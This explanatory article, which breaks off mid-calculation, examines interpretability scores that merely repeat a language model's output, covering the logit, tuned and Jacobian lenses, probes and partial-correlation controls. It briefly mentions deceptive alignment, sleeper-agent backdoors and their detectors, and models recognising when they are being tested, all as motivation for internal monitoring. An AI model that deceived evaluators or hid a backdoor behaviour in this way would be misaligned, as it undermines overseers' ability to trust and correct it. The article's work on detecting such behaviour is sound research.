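# Interpretability metrics that re-measure a model's output: how they arise and how to test for them

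## What it means for an internal measure to repeat the output

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies the inside of neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. In much of the work on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, a researcher computes a score from the numbers inside the model and presents it as a measure of something the text does not show, such as whether the model has already settled on an answer or whether it represents a statement as true. Much of the motivation comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that safety measures based on behaviour are inadequate against failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under test but has different aims.

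An internal score is useful only if it adds information beyond the output. Anyone running the model can already see its answer and, in most research settings, the probability the model gave that answer. Some scores come from deep in the network and take a fair amount of mathematics to compute, yet track little more than the model's confidence or the gap between two answer options.

### From text to probabilities

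A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after the prompt "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To write a passage, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

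Most current models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer makes two additions to the vector at every token position. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron, then works on each position by itself. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

vector after layer 16 = vector after layer 15 + attention output + perceptron output

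This running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues expand it to show that the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, leaving aside a rescaling operation called layer normalisation. So whatever layer 10 added is still in the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancelled it. An activation is any internal vector of this kind, taken at one layer and one token position.

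The prediction depends only on the final-layer vector at the last position. The model multiplies that vector by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

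Suppose a prompt asks whether a statement is true, and the only possible next tokens are "true", with a logit of 2, and "false", with a logit of 1. Softmax gives "true" a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), which is about 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and "false" the remaining 0.27. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, which is 1 in this example.

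Output confidence is any summary of how certain the output distribution is, such as the highest probability, which is 0.73 in the example, or the entropy, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over the tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With two tokens, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely, and in the example it is 0.84 bits. Raising the logit of "true" from 2 to 4 increases its probability to 0.95 and lowers the entropy to 0.28 bits. With two options, the size of the logit difference determines both summaries, which leave out only its sign, meaning which answer is ahead.

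### Reading the layers in between

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations. They run many inputs through the model, save the activation for each, label each input (true or false, singular or plural) and fit the probe to predict the label. The most common kind is linear, which means it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. High accuracy shows that someone could extract the property from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

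Lenses translate an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary, without external labels. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix from the end of the model to a middle layer, as though the computation had stopped there. On the sequence A B C A B, for instance, the lens may show the token C entering the top twenty at layer 6 of a twelve-layer model and ranking first at the last layer. Middle layers may store information in a different format from the last layer, so the tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer, trained to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer, on average across many prompts.

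In activation patching, a researcher saves an activation from one run of a model, inserts it into a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one layer and position at a time, with those from a run that had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and recorded the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". (This equals the logit difference, since the softmax total cancels.) Three groups of activations affected this difference. The first was over the city's name. The second was at the very end of the prompt, and applying the unembedding matrix directly to it gave tokens such as "true". The third was over the statement's last word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark took it to represent whether the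 statement is true.

### Circular metrics and three routes of leakage

A metric is circular if it is offered as a measure of a model's internal state but adds little or nothing to what the model's output already reveals. Social scientists who build measurements would say it lacks incremental validity. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which deals with social measures computed from numerical representations of text, requires a new measure to be distinct from known nuisance variables and to help predict an independent label, such as human coding, when those variables are already included as predictors. For a circular metric, the nuisance variable is the model's output.

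An internal measure can repeat the output only in part. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3 percent of the raw probe signal across 14 models, leaving about 40 percent. The degree of repetition also depends on what counts as the output. A score may add information to the word "true" but none to the word together with its probability, so anyone claiming that a measure goes beyond the output should specify which output they mean.

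Output leakage is the route by which information about the output enters a score. That route can be the score's formula, its labels, or a correlation.

A measure repeats the output most directly when its formula contains the output. At the final layer, the logit lens multiplies the final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which is exactly how the model computes its logits. A researcher who called the resulting gap between "true" and "false" an internal measure of conviction would have renamed the logit difference. The output can also be harder to spot in a formula, as one factor in a product or inside a gradient, and finding it then takes some algebra. Patching results contain the output too, but this isn't a problem because Marks and Tegmark set out to measure an effect on the answer, so their measurement had to include it.

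A measure can repeat the output through its training labels even when its formula does not include the output. A linear probe scores a new input using only an activation and fixed weights, but if its training labels came from the model's own answers, it has learned to pick out whatever in the activation predicts the answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) provides an example. The study inserts a hint into multiple-choice questions and trains a linear probe to detect whether the model internally relies on the hint. To label the training questions, it runs each one with and without the hint and compares the two output distributions, using a threshold of 0.1. The probe therefore learns to predict a shift in output probabilities. This can still be useful, since a single run with the hint does not show the shift and the probe makes the second run unnecessary. However, high accuracy cannot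 confirm that the shift amounts to internal reliance, because the labels assume that it does. The study also reports a behavioural metric as a separate check. The tuned lens is a similar case, since it is trained to match the final output distribution. Barez and colleagues caution that its corrections may yield predictions that resemble the final output and obscure the steps in between.

Training a probe on labels from outside the model, such as correct answers, reduces the risk that it merely repeats the model's output, but how much depends on how often the model is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trains two versions of its probes on arithmetic questions, one to predict the number the model will give and one to predict the correct result, with nothing else changed. If a model gets 95 percent of 1,000 sums right, the two sets of labels agree on 950 of them.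 Only the other 50 can distinguish a probe for the right answer from a probe for the model's answer, so the study tests whether its probes still recover the correct result when the model's prediction is wrong.

Even if neither a measure's formula nor its labels depend on the output, the measure can repeat the output when the property of interest and the output are correlated across the chosen examples. Marks and Tegmark checked for one version of this, in which the output is the probability the model assigns to the statement's own text. On plain statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth correlated with the log probability from LLaMA-2-70B at r = 0.85, so a probe that did well on them might have been detecting either truth or how probable the wording was. On the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model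 still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it. Training and testing on both forms together removes the correlation, which is one reason Marks and Tegmark built the negated sets.

The output that leaks into a measure can also be text the model writes before its final answer. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning a model writes out its working before it answers, and several studies have trained probes on activations from the middle of that working to find out when the model has settled on an answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, suspected that such probes might be detecting the next word. They took puzzles with several candidate answers and found places where the model, Qwen3.5-4B, was about to name a wrong candidate and had not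 yet named the right one. At these places they fitted the same kind of probe twice, once to the candidate about to appear and once to the eventual final answer. The probes recovered the coming candidate 96.6 percent of the time, against a baseline of 23.4 percent, and the final answer 22.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 18.6 percent. Probe accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion and 85.7 percent one token before.

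The main result in that experiment came from layer 32, the model's last, where one would expect the next word to dominate, but the probes already recovered the coming candidate 90.6 percent of the time at layer 20. Han and colleagues got a different result with another model (Qwen3-8B), exam questions instead of puzzles, and a probe that took in the whole preceding text. In that setting they could read both targets, and the final answer much more strongly. Because the model, questions and probe all changed at once, they do not say which change made the final answer easier to read than the coming candidate.

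### Why correlation with the output is no fault

A good internal measure should be related to the output, because the middle layers lie on the path to the logits and what the model computes there is supposed to affect what comes out. Herrmann and Levinstein include this relation in their account of what would make a representation inside a language model count as belief-like. Their four requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Use requires that the model tend to draw on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when determining its output probabilities. A representation whose value had no bearing on any answer would fail this requirement.

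Their account also doesn't require a model's beliefs to match its outputs perfectly. Outputs depend on other things besides beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would be as useful to a model trying to deceive as to one trying to tell the truth. People want an internal measure for cases where belief and answer differ, because the answer is enough when they agree.

A correlation between a direction in the activations and the model's answer supports the claim that the direction carries information about the answer. No such correlation, however high, can show that the direction reveals what the model believes when its answer may not. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an example from models that write out conclusions. Probes on the writing model's activations seemed to predict whether a conclusion was correct. But the models mostly failed by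 writing fragments and half-conclusions, which were visible in the text, and a baseline of ten surface features such as length and completeness did better than the probes. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probes. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) The study does not conclude that the activations hold nothing more than the output does, only that the usual design cannot show that they do, because what is visible in the output already explains the probes' success.

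If a score adds no information beyond the model's output, that is evidence against the score, but the model may still have an internal state that the score does not detect.

### The belief score

The belief score is a hypothetical metric that illustrates this. A researcher wants to use it to find out whether a model believes the statements it is given. The researcher shows the model a few thousand short factual statements, asks after each one whether it is true, and records whether the model answers "true" or "false". For each statement, the researcher also saves one activation, the residual-stream vector at a middle layer, taken at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

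1. Average the activations for all the statements the model answered "true", and separately for all those it answered "false".
2. Subtract the "false" average from the "true" average. The result is a direction in activation space.
3. For a new statement, project its activation onto that direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up. The sum is the belief score.

With vectors of only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for "true" and (1, 0) for "false". The direction is then (2, 1). A new statement with the activation (2, 2) scores 2×2 + 1×2 = 6, and one with the activation (1, 1) scores 3. The point halfway between the two averages scores 4.5, so the researcher reads the 6 as belief and the 3 as disbelief. The researcher then tests the score on 1,000 statements that were not used to find the direction, and presents it as a way to see whether the model believes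 what it is told.

The method behind the belief score has worked well elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark used the same subtraction of averages and found that it generalised about as well as more elaborate probes and picked out directions with more causal influence on the output. Barez and colleagues describe a related detector, which MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to catch "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. Its AUROC exceeded 99 percent. The belief score differs from both in its labels, which are based on what the model answered. Marks and Tegmark labelled statements by whether they were true, and the sleeper-agent detector used short dialogues labelled by whether the text ended in "yes" or "no".

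There is a decent reason to use the model's own answers as labels. A model can be mistaken, so a researcher who wants its beliefs rather than the facts would mislabel every one of its honest errors by sorting on truth. But the answers are also the output, which leaves the label route open, because the direction is by construction the one along which "true" answers and "false" answers differ on average. Suppose the score and the answer then disagree on 50 of the 1,000 statements. The researcher would like to call these the cases where the model said one thing and believed another. But the direction was built to separate the answers, and by that standard the 50 are misses, so the set-up so far gives no way to distinguish a hidden belief from a miss.

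The belief score could also repeat the output through correlation. Statements about well-known facts may produce both confident answers and extreme scores, whatever the score measures. The score may also contain part of the logit difference, even though no logit appears in its formula. The researcher takes the activation at the position just before the answer, and the residual stream is a running sum, so the mid-layer vector is one of the terms in the final vector from which the model computes its logits. How much of the logit difference the score contains for this reason depends on how the belief direction is oriented relative to the unembedding rows for "true" and "false".

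### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain researchers had already described a related problem. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data both to select what to analyse and to test the effect of interest. A brain scan divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, or voxels, and a researcher who keeps the voxels that seem to respond to some condition will also keep those that did so by luck. To demonstrate the problem, Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose voxels using all of their data and only then split the data into a training half and a test half. They could apparently decode both the category of picture a person was viewing and the task the person was performing, each with more than 90 percent accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When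 they selected voxels from independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and the task, though they could still decode picture category with about 75 percent accuracy. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis of this kind.

Independent data fix double dipping, because chance patterns do not repeat. They do not fix the belief score, which the researcher already tested on fresh statements. The leakage remained because the relationship between activations and answers also holds for new statements. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls this second problem a circular analysis of knowledge, whereas double dipping is a circular analysis of noise. In a circular analysis of knowledge, researchers test a new idea against a null model that omits an established fact.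 When the idea passes, they have explained the same data twice. Rubinov estimates that more than three thousand network-neuroscience studies over a decade had this problem. The solution is to test whether the new feature outperforms a benchmark model that includes the established facts. For a language model, the established fact is the output, which is left out when the belief score is compared only with chance.

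## Derivations: measures that contain the output by construction

Some internal measures overlap with the output by definition, and a few lines of algebra can show this before anyone runs an experiment. The derivations start with the logit difference because several widely used measures are versions of it.

### The logit difference is a projection

Before a model multiplies its final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix, it normalises the vector. Many current models use RMS normalisation, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes as

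N(h) = Γh / r(h)

Here h is the final vector and r(h) is its root mean square: square each number, average the squares and take the square root. Γ stands for a set of learned multipliers, one for each number in the vector, which are the same for every prompt. The logit of a token is the dot product of N(h) with that token's row u in the unembedding matrix (multiply the two lists number by number and add up). The logit difference is therefore

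u_true · N(h) − u_false · N(h) = (u_true − u_false) · N(h)

The unembedding rows for the two tokens are fixed parts of the model, so their difference is a fixed direction. The logit difference is the projection of the normalised final vector onto that direction, multiplied by the direction's length. Any score that projects the normalised final vector onto this direction is therefore the logit difference, up to that constant factor.

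The multipliers can move from the vector to the rows without changing the result. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this when it folds the linear parts of the normalisation into the unembedding matrix. Writing w for Γ(u_true − u_false), which I'll call the answer direction, gives

logit difference = w · h / r(h)

The scale r(h) has to stay where it is, because it depends on the vector. It is positive and the same for every token, so it affects the size of the logit difference but never its sign. (Older models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the vector's mean and often adds a constant. Both steps are linear, so the argument still works.)

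Suppose vectors have two numbers, every multiplier is 1, the row for "true" is (1, 3), the row for "false" is (0, 5), and the final vector is (7, 1). The root mean square of the final vector is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2). The logit of "true" is 1×1.4 + 3×0.2 = 2, and the logit of "false" is 0×1.4 + 5×0.2 = 1. The answer direction is (1, −2), and its dot product with the normalised vector is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, which equals the difference between the two logits.

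### The logit lens and the truth margin

The logit lens applies this calculation to the vector at an earlier layer. At the last layer, it therefore returns the model's own output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

In the example, let the vector at a middle layer be (1, 1), and let the later layers add (6, 0) to make (7, 1). The root mean square of (1, 1) is 1, so the lens gives "true" a logit of 4 and "false" a logit of 5. The difference is −1, which favors "false", but the model goes on to answer "true". A middle-layer reading can therefore differ from the output, even though the last reading must match it.

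Researchers sometimes turn the sequence into a score. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about images. They defined a "truth margin" at each layer as the logit-lens score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other token. At the last layer this is the ordinary output margin, and it is positive exactly when the model's top token is correct. For two of their three models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the margin peaked at the last layer, where it averaged 9.20 and 8.40, so both peak values are measurements of the output.

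The path to the peak gives information that the model's answer does not. When PaliGemma, the third model, wrongly answered "no" to a question about whether a dog was wearing a collar, the logit lens showed the correct token rising through layers 0 to 10 before it lost out at layer 14.

Mann and colleagues also used the margin to predict whether an answer was correct. It reached AUROCs of 0.72, 0.70 and 0.63 on the three models, against 0.53 to 0.55 for output confidence. The comparison is uneven because only the margin is computed using the correct answer. On yes/no questions, a last-layer margin would separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly by construction, so the reported figures presumably come from earlier layers. Whichever layer it comes from, the margin can't be used to monitor a model on questions whose correct answers are unknown.

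### Direct logit attribution

A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. Since the residual stream is a running sum, direct logit attribution can use this to divide the logit difference among the parts of the model:

contribution of a part = w · (what the part added) / r(h)

In the example, the middle-layer vector (1, 1) contributes (1 − 2)/5 = −0.2 and the later layers' vector (6, 0) contributes 6/5 = 1.2. The contributions must sum to the logit difference, which is 1, so confirming that they do only checks the arithmetic and provides no information about the model.

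The parts add up to the logit only if the sum includes all of them, even the starting vector. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) leaves out the token and position embeddings, so its sum equals the layers' contribution and not the whole logit. The parts must also share one scale, the root mean square of the complete final vector, which is 5 here. If each part used its own root mean square, the two contributions would be −1 and about 1.41, which do not add up to 1.

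Holding the scale fixed also means that a contribution describes a share of this output but does not predict what the output would be without the other parts. The attribution assigns the middle-layer vector a contribution of −0.2, but if the later layers added nothing, the scale would fall from 5 to 1 and the logit difference would be −1.

The total of the contributions only repeats the output, but Oskin's results show how much can be learned from how that total divides among components. Across 18 models, the contributions pushing against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net amount in its favour. A single prediction seemed to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when measured against the absolute total. When measured against the net, 53 components accounted for 90 percent of a prediction in the small model he studied most closely. He then ran an experiment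 that, unlike the sum, could have failed. He kept only eight components at a position, set the others there to zero and ran the model again. It still produced the same token, whereas eight random components did not do so on any of 115 predictions.

A researcher can also use attribution to find how much of the logit difference the belief score contains directly. The belief direction in the earlier example was (2, 1). Its dot product with the answer direction (1, −2) is zero, so with these rows the belief score's formula contains none of the middle layer's contribution to the logit difference. If the belief direction had been (1, −2), the belief score would have been that contribution multiplied by 5. In a real model, a researcher can compute the cosine between the two directions. A value near zero rules out only this direct path. Later layers can still read one direction and write to another,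 and the score can still depend on the output through the labels, which came from the model's answers.

### The tuned lens is a forecast

The tuned lens's learned correction is a matrix plus a constant, trained only to match the model's final output. High agreement with that output is therefore a sign that training worked. It can't show that the model has already reached its answer at an early layer, because the lens may have learned to predict the answer from information that the model has yet to process.

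Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs of such guessing in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that required getting from a planet to its colour, the logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the added constant. The constant is the same for every input, so the better agreement at those depths carries no information about the prompt.

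They also assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted token. The tuned lens did worst at finding these concepts. In two of the sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. A lens built to predict the next token will mostly return punctuation there.

### The Jacobian lens

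Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 to find what a model is disposed to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, each entry gives how much one number in a final-layer vector changes when one number in an earlier vector increases very slightly. The slopes differ from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

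The symbol ℓ stands for the layer, t for the position of the nudge, and t′ for the same position or any later one. The average runs over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each and produces one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then proceeds as the model would at the end:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. The two lenses often agree. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of knowledge that the model Minerva-7B reveals only on request, examined 125 cases in the middle layers. The Jacobian lens identified 25 prompts as suppressed, and the logit lens identified 21 of those 25.

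The output enters this formula twice, through the unembedding matrix and through the slopes of the final layer. The gap between "true" and "false" under the lens is w · J_ℓh_ℓ / r(J_ℓh_ℓ), which is the earlier identity with J_ℓh_ℓ in place of the final vector. At the last layer the two coincide. A nudge to the final vector at one position changes that vector by exactly the same amount and leaves the other positions alone, so the average Jacobian is a multiple of the identity, and the normalisation cancels the multiple. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues actually took slopes of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

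The Jacobian also extends the check on the belief score. Suppose the later layers, on average, add a vector's second number to its first. They then turn the belief direction (2, 1) into (3, 1), whose dot product with the answer direction (1, −2) is 1. The belief direction therefore has an indirect share in the logit difference, even though its direct share is zero.

The formula explains a shift that Gurnee and colleagues saw in the last layers. They asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and applied the lens partway through "crookedly". The top token was "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. Across ordinary text, the lens's accuracy at predicting the next token was close to zero in the early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped at about layer 92, near the end.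 Gurnee and colleagues call the layers after that point "motor" layers and those from about 38 to 92 the "workspace". They concede that they drew the boundary between the two partly after the fact, have no principled definition of how they differ, and sometimes find next-token predictions in the workspace too.

They claim that the workspace readouts neither echo the input nor predict the next token. The citrus example supports this, and an arithmetic example supports it more strongly. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, its readouts contained "nine" and then "seven", although neither number was in the prompt or the copied text. The lens was also the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token distribution, behind even the logit lens at most depths.

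But the next token is only a small part of the output. The slopes include later positions, so the lens could be picking up words that the model is about to write. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) describes such a case. Words for "false" appeared in the middle-layer readouts and then faded, which looked like a verdict the model had suppressed. But when the model wrote 12 more tokens, 17 of 20 continuations stated a verdict openly. Much of the signal also came from the wording of the prompt, since the template alone raised the weight on those words by 2.4 to 3.5 orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore need to let the model finish before calling a word hidden, because a word missing from the next token may still appear in the next sentence.

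### When the average Jacobian is a regression slope

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, made the link to forecasting precise. They treat the rest of the network as a function f, which takes an activation h at one layer and position and returns the average of the final-layer vectors from that position onwards. There are two ways to summarise f with a single matrix. One is the average Jacobian. The other is least-squares regression, which finds the matrix W and constant b that make Wh + b the best linear prediction of f(h) across the data. The regression slope is

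W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(h) is the covariance of the activations, a table of how their numbers vary together.

The derivation goes from the first summary to the second. Let p be the probability density of the activations. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, which gives

average Jacobian = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

E is the average over activations, and the score function s gives the direction in which their density rises fastest. If the activations are Gaussian with mean μ, the score function is −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹, which is W*. So for Gaussian activations, the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best linear forecast of future final-layer vectors. This is a form of Stein's lemma.

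For example, let f(x) = x³, whose slope at x is 3x². If x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope and the slope of the regression of f(x) on x are both 3. If we keep the same function but let x be −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the regression line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1.

The theorem needs f to be differentiable, the density to be smooth and positive everywhere, and f to grow slowly enough that the boundary terms in the integration vanish. Yan and colleagues also derive two error terms. The first is the curvature that no straight line can follow:

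E‖f(h) − (E[f(h)] + W*(h − μ))‖²

The second error is the gap between the two slopes when the activations are not Gaussian. It equals E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) q(h)ᵀ], where q is the difference between the true score function and the Gaussian one. On Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank toward the final layer. Yan and colleagues suggest this is why the lens fails in early layers.

Real activations probably break the Gaussian assumption in the same way as the second example. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes the activity the lens picks out as highly non-Gaussian and "spiky", as one would expect of concepts that are either on or off.

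Even if every activation were Gaussian, the regression and the Jacobian could still differ. The theorem treats the future as a function of one activation, but later layers also depend on activations at other positions in the text. A Jacobian holds those other activations fixed, while a regression lets them vary along with the one being studied. If a text about basketball has the concept active at twenty positions, a regression on any one of them also attributes to it the effects of the other nineteen.

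The theorem shows when the Jacobian lens would equal a forecast, but not that it is one in practice. Yan and colleagues' measurements suggest that the two are closest in the late layers, where the lens approaches the model's output anyway. They match less closely in the middle layers, where people most want to use the lens.

The same paper has some evidence on whether the lens's ability to predict the next token can be separated from its ability to find concepts. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens without the slopes from each position to itself. The number of final layers in which the top readout matched the next token fell by a third, from an average of 0.94 to 0.63, and the number of places where a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten fell by a fifth. They had expected to remove one ability and keep the other, and they describe the work as unfinished.

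### A Jacobian and a regression answer different questions

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review written at Anthropic's request, that the two methods measure different things. A regression estimates what the final layer will probably contain, given that a concept is active now. That estimate covers everything that tends to accompany the concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to reach. A Jacobian measures what the model would be more likely to say if the concept were very slightly more active. This change is too small to set off new reasoning in the later layers, so the result stays closer to what the activation already contains.

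I think Nanda is right, and the theorem doesn't contradict him, because two questions can have the same answer under special conditions. The comparison with the tuned lens fits his account but isn't a clean test of it, because the tuned lens predicts the output distribution at one position, while Yan and colleagues' regression predicts an average of future vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where they built a "template lens" to handle words that take several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages leading up to the word, and the researchers averaged the activations just before it, then adjusted for the mean and covariance of all the activations. They justified the method with Stein's lemma, but noted that the lemma's assumptions do not hold exactly. On concepts with a one-token name, the template lens did about as well as the Jacobian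 lens. However, it sometimes gave the answer prematurely in early layers, as the tuned lens does, which is the fault Nanda's argument predicts for a correlational method.

### Swapping the intermediate concept

A readout may include a concept that the model isn't using. To test whether the model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly an activation pointed along the lens directions for two tokens, swapped the two amounts, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and let the model continue. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

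The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would be directly editing the answer and the result would be much less interesting. In a similar example from Nanda, the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. If this overlap fully explained the swap's effect, swapping the answer itself at the same layers should work at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept.

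On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate in the workspace layers changed the result more than swapping the answer did, and it took effect about 17 percent earlier. This is the best evidence in the paper that the lens finds something other than an early copy of the output. But it comes from trials in which the swap succeeded, so we can conclude little from it about the 30 percent that failed.

The result also did not hold in another model. Nanda and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts, and found that swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the facts this model could handle were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are related. This explanation is plausible but post hoc, and until someone tries harder prompts on an open model, the evidence for the key comparison comes only from Anthropic's own models.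 The replication succeeded on translation and spelling-error tasks but failed on poetry and arithmetic, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes or a weaker model.

Two other swaps are harder to explain as edits to the answer. In one, Claude was completing a couplet, and its readouts included "fight" as the planned rhyme. Exchanging "fight" for "light" changed the next word from "coming" to "morning", which was not part of the swap. In the other, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Exchanging the directions for repeating and switching reversed the choice in both cases, although each direction can lead to either letter, depending on the previous choice.

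Swaps that change what the model reports are weaker evidence. When the model had silently picked soccer and the researchers swapped it for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split each concept's vector into a part that lens directions could reconstruct and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. The difference is large, but the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so the first part had some advantage by construction.

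### What an output-anchored definition implies

The Jacobian lens defines every direction by its average effect on the model's output. Its readings must therefore approach the output in the last layers, and agreement there is not a discovery. For the same reason, a concept with no word of its own may be hard to find, and a state with no effect on the model's words will not appear at all, so an empty readout is poor evidence that a state is absent.

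A middle-layer reading can still differ from the model's output on the current prompt. The matrix comes from other prompts, and the current prompt supplies only the activation. The reading would match the output only if the remaining layers transformed this activation linearly, and in the same way they transform activations on average.

The lens also does not capture everything that shapes the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap evidently did not change the information that kept it writing in Spanish.

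The researcher with the belief score could replace the score's direction with the lens's direction for "true" minus the lens's direction for "false". This would remove the labels from the calculation, and one route of leakage with them, but it would put the output into the formula. At the last layer, the new score would equal the logit difference multiplied by a positive scale factor, so the two would always favour the same answer. At a middle layer, the score could be negative for a statement that the model goes on to call true, as the logit lens reading was in the two-number example. The negative score might reflect a belief the model does not express, or an unfinished calculation that later layers corrected, and the algebra can't distinguish the two. Gurnee and colleagues face a similar choice when they use lens readings to judge whether a model knows it is being tested.

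## Regression controls: what remains after output confidence is removed

Algebra can show that a score contains the output, but it cannot rule out overlap that enters through the labels or through correlation. Researchers have to measure that overlap on data. They usually regress the score on the output, then test whether the residual, the part of the score that the output doesn't predict, still correlates with the outcome.

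### Partial correlation

Let x be the internal score, y the outcome it should track, and z a measure of the output. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts x from z and keeps the prediction errors, called residuals, then does the same for y. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It follows from the three ordinary correlations:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

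The product r_xz r_yz is the correlation that x and y would have if the output were the only link between them. The numerator is the observed correlation minus this product, and the denominator rescales that difference to the variation left in both variables after the output is removed.

Suppose that, over the 1,000 test statements, the belief score correlates 0.50 with truth and 0.80 with the logit difference, and the logit difference correlates 0.60 with truth. A score made of nothing but the logit difference and some unrelated noise would already correlate 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 with truth. The belief score does only slightly better:

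(0.50 − 0.48) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

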